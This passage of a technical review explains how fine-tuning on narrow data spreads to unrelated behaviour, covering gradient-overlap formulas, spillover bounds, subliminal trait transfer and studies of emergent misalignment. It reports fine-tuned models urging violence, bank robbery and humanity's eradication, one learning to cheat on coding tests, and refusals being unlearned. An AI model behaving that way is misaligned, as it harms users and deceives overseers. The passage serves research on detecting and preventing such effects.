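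The researchers suggest that bad medical advice is closer than insecure code to the model's existing misaligned behaviour, so even full fine-tuning on the advice would strengthen that behaviour. This would explain the middle row of the table, but by their direct measure, the two datasets are almost equally close. The contrast between methods may also be specific to this model. In the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, LoRA on insecure code produced little misalignment at any rank, so full fine-tuning had little room to produce less.

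Limiting the number of directions does not always affect the result, either. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments with German answers, the model learned the trait equally well with LoRA at every rank from 1 to 64. With full fine-tuning, it learned the trait in all nine runs but later lost it in six, perhaps because the learning rate was different. The result of the comparison of methods on Qwen2.5-32B may also depend on the checkpoint, since the comparison used a single finished pre-training run, and Wen and colleagues found that insecure code can push neighbouring checkpoints in opposite directions. Repeating the comparison at several checkpoints of one run would show whether LoRA is generally more likely to spread this lesson, or was more likely to here only because of the state in which Qwen2.5-32B finished pre-training.

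## How a change made on some inputs reaches others

A model uses largely the same weights for every input, so training it to refuse a question about poisons also changes how it computes an answer to a question about soup. The effect may be too small to notice, or it may be large. A short formula gives the approximate size of the effect for a single gradient step.

### A single gradient step

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be one number that the model computes for an input $x$, such as the score it gives to refusing. A gradient step on $x$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla L(x)$. The gradient $\nabla f(x')$ lists how strongly the output at another input $x'$ responds to each weight, so the output there changes by about

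$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\, \nabla f(x') \cdot \nabla L(x)$$

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula is first-order, meaning it leaves out effects proportional to $\eta^2$ and higher powers, which hardly matter when the step is small.

Suppose a model has three weights, and the gradient of its output is (1, 1, 0) at the trained input and (0, 1, 1) at another. Let the loss be the output, so that training pushes the output down, and let the learning rate $\eta$ be 0.1. One step lowers each of the first two weights by 0.1. The output falls by 0.2 on the trained input. It also falls by 0.1 on the other input, because both outputs depend on the second weight.

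| Input | Gradient of the output | Dot product with (1, 1, 0) | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained input | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | −0.2 |
| Shares one weight | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −0.1 |
| Shares no weight | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Shares one weight, with the opposite sign | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | +0.1 |

The same arithmetic explains the regression in the previous section. In a linear model, the gradient of the output is the input, which was (3, 1) for the training examples and (0, 1) for the trigger alone. The dot product of these two gradients is 1, while that of the training gradient with itself is 10, so the trigger alone produced a tenth of the output.

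A language model has a score for every possible token, so its version of the formula needs matrices. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives it for classifiers, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the first token of a language model's answer:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x)$$

$G$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the token scores at the trained prompt, and it shrinks as the model learns the wanted answer. $K$ contains the dot products between the gradients of the scores at the trained prompt and those at another prompt. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Only $K$ compares the two prompts, so it largely determines which other prompts an example affects.

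*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) splits $K$ into two parts. One is the dot product of the activations from which the model computes its token scores, and the other covers the effects of all earlier weights. Training on one prompt can therefore strongly affect the model's output on another that shares no words with it, if the model represents the two similarly just before it answers. This is one reason to expect distances between activations to help predict where misalignment appears.

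The loss on an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the change at $x'$ is also a sum, with one term per training token. A few tokens could therefore cause most of an unwanted effect. *TAME* (2026) looks for such tokens in the data that cause emergent misalignment. It scores individual response tokens, because a score for a whole example cannot show which tokens carry the harmful signal.

How well the formula describes a full training run depends on whether the gradients stay roughly constant. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that $K$ remained fairly stable in an experiment on handwritten digits. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a language model, though only RoBERTa with 125 million weights and LoRA. They compared the fine-tuned model with a linear approximation that keeps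 the gradients at their starting values:

$$\bar f(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x) \cdot (\bar\theta - \theta_0)$$

When the two models judged whether film reviews were positive, their outputs differed by 2.79 after ordinary fine-tuning. A moderate penalty on moving the weights reduced the difference to 2.30 and hardly changed accuracy. A much stronger penalty reduced it to 1.71 but lowered accuracy by about two points. With weak penalties, however, the difference was larger than with none. So the formula is a reasonable guide to the early steps and to short training that moves the weights only a little, but it can't reliably predict the result of a long run.

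### Parts that do more than one job

In a real model, gradients overlap when two inputs use the same parts in similar ways. A part often does more than a study of one task reveals. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined attention heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad sample of text. Earlier work had found that one head helps compute the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". In a plot of the head's activations, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

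Another attention head was known for choosing the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the inputs that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to have a more general role of finding earlier content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. It does this when the model labels a sentence's sentiment and when the model follows a dialogue between two speakers.

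Training that changes one of these heads for one task could therefore change what it does on others. This should happen more easily in the second head than in the first. A head can write unrelated results in different directions of its output, so training could change how the first head handles line breaks while barely affecting how it handles years. The gradients from the two tasks would then have a small dot product, even though both tasks use the head. In the second head, the weights that determine where it attends map "correct answer" and other kinds of relevant content to nearly the same place, so training those weights on multiple-choice questions would probably affect the head's other uses too. Luger and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model, so this is a prediction, but it shows why knowing which heads two tasks share isn't enough to forecast spillover.

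### A lower bound on spillover

The first-order formula concerns one step on one example. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a result about a complete fine-tuning run. Under certain conditions, a model that learns new answers to a few examples must also change its outputs elsewhere by at least a certain amount. The main conditions are:

- Training uses gradient descent on squared error and ends up fitting the examples.
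- The number of outputs to fit is much smaller than the number of weights, and no training gradient is close to a combination of the others.
- The initial errors are small enough, and the gradients change slowly enough near the starting weights, that a linear approximation works well.
- Every direction in which the training gradients can move the weights also affects the other inputs.

The last condition has a precise measure, which Awasthi and colleagues call tangent-space overlap. For a model with one output, it is

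$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(\nabla f(x') \cdot v)^2\big]$$

where $v$ ranges over all directions of length 1 that are combinations of the training gradients. For each direction, the expression gives the average squared effect on the other inputs of moving the weights one unit that way, and $\gamma^2$ is the smallest of these effects. The theorem then states that

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(f_{\hat\theta}(x') - f_{\theta_0}(x'))^2\big] \ \geq\ c \left(\frac{\gamma\, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

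where $\hat\theta$ are the weights after training, $r_0$ is the list of initial errors on the training examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest change in the training outputs that one unit of weight movement can produce, and $c$ is a constant.

The proof for a linear model is short. The weights must move by at least $\lVert r_0 \rVert / \sigma_{\max}$ to remove the errors, and gradient descent moves them only along combinations of the training gradients. Each unit of movement in these directions changes the other outputs by at least $\gamma$ in root mean square. Most of the full proof shows that the argument still holds despite curvature when the weights move only a little.

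In the three-weight model, suppose the output at the trained input, with gradient (1, 1, 0), must rise by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by (½, ½, 0), the smallest change that fits the example, with length 0.71. This also raises the output at the other input, with gradient (0, 1, 1), by ½. The theorem's expression $\gamma \lVert r_0 \rVert / \sigma_{\max}$ gives the same value, since $\gamma = 0.71$, $\lVert r_0 \rVert = 1$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 1.41$.

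The theorem implies that keeping the weights near their starting values isn't enough to limit side effects, because it applies precisely when the weights stay close. Developers often try this with a low learning rate or a penalty on distance from the starting weights. With a lower learning rate, training mostly takes more steps to reach the same weights. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from fitting the examples does reduce spillover, but only by reducing the learning too.

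Avoiding spillover can require moving the weights further. If the developer adds the second input to the training set with its old output as the target, gradient descent changes the three-weight model's weights by (⅔, ⅓, −⅓). This raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, but moves the weights a distance of 0.82 instead of 0.71.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear models and small networks, the most complex of which had one attention layer followed by a block of neurons. They trained each model on inputs from two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on a few inputs from A with changed labels. They measured spillover as the average squared change in the outputs on B. In one experiment, the inputs in each population varied mainly along six directions, and the researchers set how many of these the populations shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover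 in the attention model rose from 0.006 when they shared none to 0.149 when they shared all six. A penalty on distance made the weights move much less, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large.

Another experiment tested whether inputs near the training examples change the most. Both populations had the same average, but the researchers spread B out more and more widely, so that its inputs lay further from the training examples. Spillover grew with distance, which rules out closeness as a general explanation. Part of this growth is expected, however, because in a linear model, doubling the size of an input doubles how much its output changes for the same change in the weights. The first experiment shows that one kind of similarity between inputs, the directions they share, does predict spillover.

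The basic lesson should carry over to large language models, because the first-order formula holds for any model with smooth outputs and small enough steps. The numerical bound is much harder to apply. Language models train on log-probabilities instead of squared error, usually with Adam. They also have too many outputs, because a thousand 100-token answers, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, involve 10 billion scores, more than the number of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. The bound also weakens as examples are added, because $\gamma$ depends on the direction with the least effect elsewhere, and more examples allow more directions. Awasthi and colleagues say that emergent misalignment needs more detailed study in real language models. Even if the bound applied, it would show only that outputs change, not why training on insecure code makes a model malicious rather than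 slightly less accurate on unrelated subjects.

### Distance and direction

Researchers often use the distance the weights have moved as a warning sign, and it is easy to measure. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* argues that this sign is unreliable, reporting that two runs can move the weights by similar distances and yet generalise very differently. It calls this the drift paradox. The three-weight model shows how this is possible, because the shorter movement had a side effect and the longer one did not.

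The paper also describes what it calls trajectory lock-in. When a model trains on a narrow task under fixed conditions, its loss on the task and its broader abilities change together along a single curve. Many methods for stabilising training mainly alter how quickly the model moves along this curve, so a developer who compares two methods after the same number of steps could mistake slower learning for safer learning. Comparing them at the same task loss is fairer. The 29 learning-rate schedules described in the previous section fit this pattern, because the models that learned the risky financial advice better also tended to behave worse elsewhere. To leave the curve, according to the paper, training has to turn towards directions in which the loss surface bends more gently.

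Checking the direction of the first few steps may not be enough either. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider training that at first avoids the directions in which small changes damage safety. After a short training time $t$, the weights have changed by approximately

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\, H g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term may have almost no component along the sensitive directions while the second has a substantial one. Movement in those directions then grows with $t^2$. The damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, and so with $t^4$. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply the damage by 16.

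Springer and colleagues describe such damage as inevitable, but their proof assumes that the curvature pushes training towards the sensitive directions. Their experiments didn't measure this push, because the calculation requires too much computation for large models. Instead, they measured how much the final weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions in two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. After full fine-tuning, the overlap was clearly higher for openly harmful data, bad medical advice and risky financial advice than for ordinary data. One set of 100 harmless-looking instructions made the models more harmful without a distinctly higher overlap. With LoRA, the overlap did not reliably indicate harm. These results support the claim that direction matters, at least in full fine-tuning, but provide little evidence for the growth with $t^4$.

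### Traits carried by unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which produced the German answers in the previous section, is a striking case of spillover. Cloud and colleagues reported it in July 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A teacher model is told to love owls and generates number sequences, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the trait. A student model fine-tuned on these sequences still begins to prefer owls, so filtering out visible references to a trait is not enough to keep it from spreading. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that such students do more than name the animal, and quotes one that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

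Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose further training has changed the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. On an unrelated input $x$, its output has then changed by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta_T$. A student that starts from the original weights and learns to match this output by gradient descent on squared error takes a first step of

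$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\big(\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta_T\big)\,\nabla f(x)$$

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\big(\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta_T\big)^2 \geq 0$$

Because a square cannot be negative, to first order the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. In the three-weight model, suppose the teacher's change is (0, 1, 1). This raises its output by 2 on a question about owls with gradient (0, 1, 1), and by 1 on a number sequence with gradient (1, 1, 0). A student that learns from this sequence with $\eta = 0.1$ changes its weights by (0.1, 0.1, 0), which raises its output on the owl question by 0.1, even though it was not trained on that question.

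If the student starts from different weights, its gradients differ from the teacher's. The square then becomes a product of two different numbers, which can be negative, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even when both models start from the same weights, the guarantee applies to the teacher's change as a whole, not to every trait. The experiments also differ from the calculation because the student usually learns from numbers the teacher has written, not directly from the teacher's scores.

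Blank and colleagues looked for the same process in the activations of models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They compared the average shift that the instruction caused in the teacher's activations with the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the student's. The directions of the two shifts became more closely aligned during training, while a student trained on ordinary numbers showed almost no alignment. When the researchers kept the instruction but removed the teacher's shift direction from its activations as it wrote the numbers, the students learned almost nothing of the trait. Gradients on the teacher's numbers also had a small but consistent component along this direction, which is roughly what one would expect from the argument about shared weights.

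The training method also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. Blank and colleagues found no transfer under full fine-tuning or with plain gradient descent. They think that a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominate plain gradient descent and obscure the weak signal, while Adam scales those gradients down. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer by combining full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Transfer therefore does not always require LoRA or Adam, although plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate.

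The same study tested whether teacher and student must share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that they must, unless training on similar data produces the relevant structures in both. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of models in which the teacher preferred a certain animal. They counted the students that gave this animal a higher probability than any control student did, then measured how much the probability had risen in those students.

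| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Sharing the starting weights is therefore not necessary, but transfer was much stronger when teacher and student came from the same finished model. In a larger family of OLMo models, sharing the pre-training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. This suggests that transfer depends on how similar the models are after pre-training. Models that learn from similar text may develop gradients that overlap in similar ways, even if they start from different weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models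 often required long training that also made the student worse at ordinary text, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

Transfer is sometimes stronger when the teacher and student start from different weights than when they start from the same ones. Tang and colleagues also paired checkpoints from a single pre-training run as teachers and students. Numbers from a teacher based on one fairly early checkpoint had more effect on students based on later checkpoints than on a student based on the teacher's own checkpoint. Strong transfer needed a teacher whose numbers carried the preference and a student that responded to them, and these two properties developed at different times during pre-training.

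Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers. When the researchers replaced every number in the training data with a random one but preserved these frequencies, the data still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. In Pythia, learning to write some numbers more often was enough to change which animal the model preferred, even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals.

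## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Overlapping gradients explain why training on one kind of input changes a model's outputs on others, but not why the changes should add up to a recognisable character. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not mention them. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers proposed violence as a quick way to make money, told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity. The model sometimes wrote like a film villain, though training on bad code could instead have made it a worse programmer or more careless about facts.

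### Insecure code and bad advice

The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the model eight open-ended questions, many times each. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning how well it fits human values, and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

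In June 2025 Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and found a stronger effect. They studied models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. One with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of its answers were coherent, as summarised in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The smallest adapter Turner and colleagues tried was a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix, which means training only 8,192 numbers if the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict results like these.

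Other groups have reproduced the effect in many models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. The table shows how often each model then gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions.

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
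|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Control models trained on good advice in the same fields gave misaligned answers at most 0.4 per cent of the time, so the misalignment comes from the harmful content of the training answers, not from their subject or from fine-tuning itself.

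Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result to eight kinds of advice, including education, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to get money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the cause can't simply be the loss of safety training.

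The researchers also produced broad misbehaviour with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. In the other experiments, another model had written the bad answers, and its wording might have carried extra traces of malice. A reward is a single number and carries far less information. Its success in producing broad misbehaviour suggests that such behaviour is easy to reach from the model's starting point.

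Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when only some of the training examples are bad. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and found that subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25 per cent of the data, while insecure code did so at 75 per cent.

### How much the standard test shows

Eight questions cover very little of what people ask, and the result depends on how researchers score the answers. The essay *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model looked misaligned on the usual test after fine-tuning on harmless real-life datasets. It also reports, from a reading of the answers, that several types counted by the test did not show broad misalignment. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a wider criticism of research that describes models in human terms such as deception. They argue that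 vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests lead researchers to read too much into a model's behaviour.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a more demanding test called EMERGE, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers compare each model with itself before fine-tuning and leave out items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code isn't scored on writing malware. They also measure capability separately, so that a model that has only become worse at answering isn't counted as malicious.

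The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. Nearly all the datasets had a matching control with the same prompts but good answers, and the controls showed almost no change. The effect therefore still appeared in a stricter test. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become more common. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be chance.

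### Harmless-looking data and lost refusals

Training data can change a model's behaviour broadly even when no single example is harmful. "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors", a December 2025 paper, describes a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. None of the bird names is false or dangerous, but together they suggest a 19th-century writer. Other researchers have caused misalignment by training models on expressions of unpopular tastes. In one such dataset, the answer to a question about music is "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos."

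It is harder to see why training a model to express bad taste in music should make it malicious. Perhaps people who express such tastes online are often joking or trying to provoke. Whatever the reason, a developer who removed only harmful examples would leave data like this in the training set.

A narrow attempt to remove refusals can also spread. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, wanted models to answer requests on one sensitive subject and keep refusing on others. They collected each model's own refusals on that subject and trained it to make them less likely, without showing it any harmful answers. The loss was

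$$L(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the original refusal, $\theta_0$ the original weights, $\beta$ a positive constant and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The loss falls towards zero as the refusal becomes much less likely than it was at the start. For Mistral-7B, the refusal rates changed as follows.

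| Subject of the request | Original model | After unlearning cybersecurity refusals | After unlearning safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Training a model to unlearn safety refusals reduced its cybersecurity refusals by about 57 percentage points, as much as it reduced the safety refusals themselves. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a large effect on only one other subject. At an early layer of the model before this training, the direction for safety resembled the activations for all the other subjects, whereas the direction for cybersecurity mainly resembled those for safety. These similarities fit how widely each effect spread, but two interventions are too few to establish a rule.

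The researchers call this emergent misalignment, but they measured lost refusals, not malicious answers to innocent questions. Part of the effect is that the models simply learned to refuse less often. In Qwen2.5-7B, unlearning safety refusals cut refusals of harmless requests from 51.5 to 10.5 per cent, which many users would welcome. Adding refusals on the other subjects to the training data restored much of the lost behaviour. Mistral's refusals returned to 70 per cent on cybersecurity but only 57 per cent on bias.

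### The persona explanation

To predict the next word of novels, interviews and forum arguments, a model has to learn how different kinds of people write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, compare a pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters. The helpful assistant that users meet is one of these characters, which later training selects and refines. On this view, emergent misalignment happens in four steps:

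1. During pre-training, the model learns many characters, including malicious ones, whose traits tend to appear together.
2. Each fine-tuning example is evidence about who is speaking. A person who hides security holes in a customer's code is unlikely to be a competent and honest assistant.
3. Gradient steps strengthen the characters who would give such answers, because this lowers the loss.
4. The other traits of those characters then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

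In its strictest form, the second step is Bayes's rule. If $P(c)$ is how likely a character $c$ was before fine-tuning, then after examples with prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$ it is

$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(c) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Suppose the helpful assistant starts with a probability of 99.9 per cent and would give a particular kind of bad medical answer 1 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.1 per cent is split equally between a villain and a quack, who gives bad medical advice but is otherwise decent. Each of these two would give the bad answer half the time. Every example of such an answer then makes the villain and the quack 50 times more likely relative to the assistant. After three examples, the assistant's probability is below 1 per cent.

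But the villain and the quack are still equally likely, and 5,000 more examples of the same kind would not separate them, because they differ only on questions outside medicine, which the training data do not contain. In this calculation, how often the model proposes a bank robbery depends on how common villains and quacks were in pre-training, which the developer does not control. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one, which would favour the villain.

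Real training is not exact Bayesian inference, and Marks and colleagues also think the strict version is too strong a claim. Evidence about a speaker should not depend on the training method, yet LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced quite different rates of misalignment in the experiments described earlier. The calculation also doesn't explain why most answers often remain harmless after training on a few thousand bad examples, unless the quack is much more common than the villain.

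Still, the account explains cases that otherwise look unconnected, such as the bird names and the insecure code. It also explains why training on insecure code does little broad damage when the user's prompt asks for such code. In that case, the same answers suggest someone who follows instructions.

The account of a model as an author writing a character is harder to refute than it should be. Marks and colleagues discuss behaviour that no human character would show, such as a model that confirms that 3 + 5 = 8 in its reasoning and then denies it in its answer. They attribute this to an author too limited to write the character well. That may be right, but if awkward behaviour can be explained as bad writing, the account needs evidence beyond behaviour to support it.

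### Turning persona features up and down

Wang and colleagues looked for this support in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large set. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most after training on bad advice. They then added each of these directions to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

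The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary web text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model write like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the test questions showed any misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests.

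These are causal tests of the third and fourth steps, and they are the best evidence for the persona account. The feature existed before fine-tuning, fine-tuning increased its activity, and changing it changed behaviour on unrelated questions. The models' written reasoning also provided evidence. After being rewarded for bad answers, o3-mini sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", and it mentioned such alternative characters far more often than models rewarded for good answers did.

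However, the results do not point to a single feature as the cause. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while adding a satire feature did produce errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. No fine-tuned model's behaviour exactly matched the effect of any one feature.

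Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four models, choosing about 30 promising features in each. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, raised misalignment in an aligned model to 62 per cent, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had reached 35 per cent. To check whether strongly amplifying any feature would have the same effect, they also tested 50 features per model, picked at random from the 200 whose activity had risen most. In the three smaller models, these random features produced average misalignment of at most 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the promising ones.

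But only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment in the aligned model, and how much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment it caused. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that caused the most did not reliably reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models. So a feature that can cause misalignment is not always the one responsible for it after fine-tuning. Subtracting other features did reduce misalignment, in one case to around 1 per cent in the Gemma 2 models.

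The researchers also searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the features responsible, and found stories about villains, domination and cruelty. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. This is consistent with the persona account, because a story about a villain is evidence about the villain, not about the assistant who answers a user's question. The result contradicts the simpler idea that exposure to malicious text is enough to make a model misaligned.

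The question-and-answer pairs differed from the pages in wording as well as structure, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Wang and colleagues also had trouble producing emergent misalignment with human data. When they trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers written by people, it became misaligned only when it also became incoherent, and the rate of misalignment stayed below 1 per cent under the usual limit on incoherence. Nearly all the clear cases of emergent misalignment depend on examples written by models.

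### Distance from the examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They argue that the harm spreads from the training data like any other lesson, and most strongly to prompts that the model already represented similarly. For each test prompt $x$ they computed

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation in a middle layer of the model before the harmful training, and $\mu$ the average activation over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way, so $d$ is then 0.

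Researchers fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or on the medical, financial and sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data. They then tested the models on 822 real user prompts that left room for a harmful answer. Prompts further from the training data drew less harmful answers in every combination, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore predict, from the original model alone, roughly which prompts will draw harmful answers.

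The correlation of −0.73 overstates how precisely distance predicts harmfulness. Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and reported the result from the layer with the strongest correlation. Both choices probably make the correlation look stronger, although the pattern held across many layers. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which allow more harm, also tended to lie closer to the training data. This was not true for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

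The finding is strong evidence against the idea that training replaced the assistant with one villain who answers everything, because distance should then hardly matter, apart from such differences in opportunity. It is compatible with the more modest claim that training strengthens features of malicious characters, because training may strengthen them more on some prompts than on others, as the dot products in the previous section would lead us to expect. Zhang and colleagues found further support for this in their models trained on narrow data. Training shifted the activations on training and test prompts in similar ways, and the shifts were more alike where the original activations overlapped more.

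Li and colleagues tested the persona idea directly by comparing models trained on insecure code with original models that they had either instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness on 2,000 unselected prompts.

| Source of the harmful behaviour | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
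| Training on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 |

The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is not a persona change. The averages across models support this conclusion better than the individual models do. The instruction to be evil produced the same downward trend as the training in Olmo, but a strong upward trend in Gemma, so an average near zero does not mean there was no trend. An instruction is also present in full at every prompt, whereas a change in the weights can affect some prompts more than others. The comparison shows that training on insecure code is not equivalent to instructing a model to be evil, but both could still use some of the same features.

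### The same content in another format

The next experiment is harder to explain with the persona account. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code. For example, the answer about recorder solos became the output of a Python function. They also rewrote the insecure code as advice. Although the content stayed the same, training on the code versions produced less misalignment than training on the advice versions, with an average drop of 52.5 per cent.

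Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is presumably no more trustworthy for writing it in Python, so if the content of the examples were the only evidence about the speaker, changing the format should have made little difference. One possible reply is that people expect odd values in sample code, so code reveals less about its author. The distance account explains the difference more simply, because the test questions and the advice examples both ask for advice and opinions in ordinary language. But about half of the effect remained on average, so much of what the model learned from code did carry over to conversation.

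Researchers find a misalignment direction by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers. Earlier work reported that this direction is almost the same in models trained on different harmful datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues confirmed the similarity among datasets written as advice or chat, but not between those datasets and code datasets.

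| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
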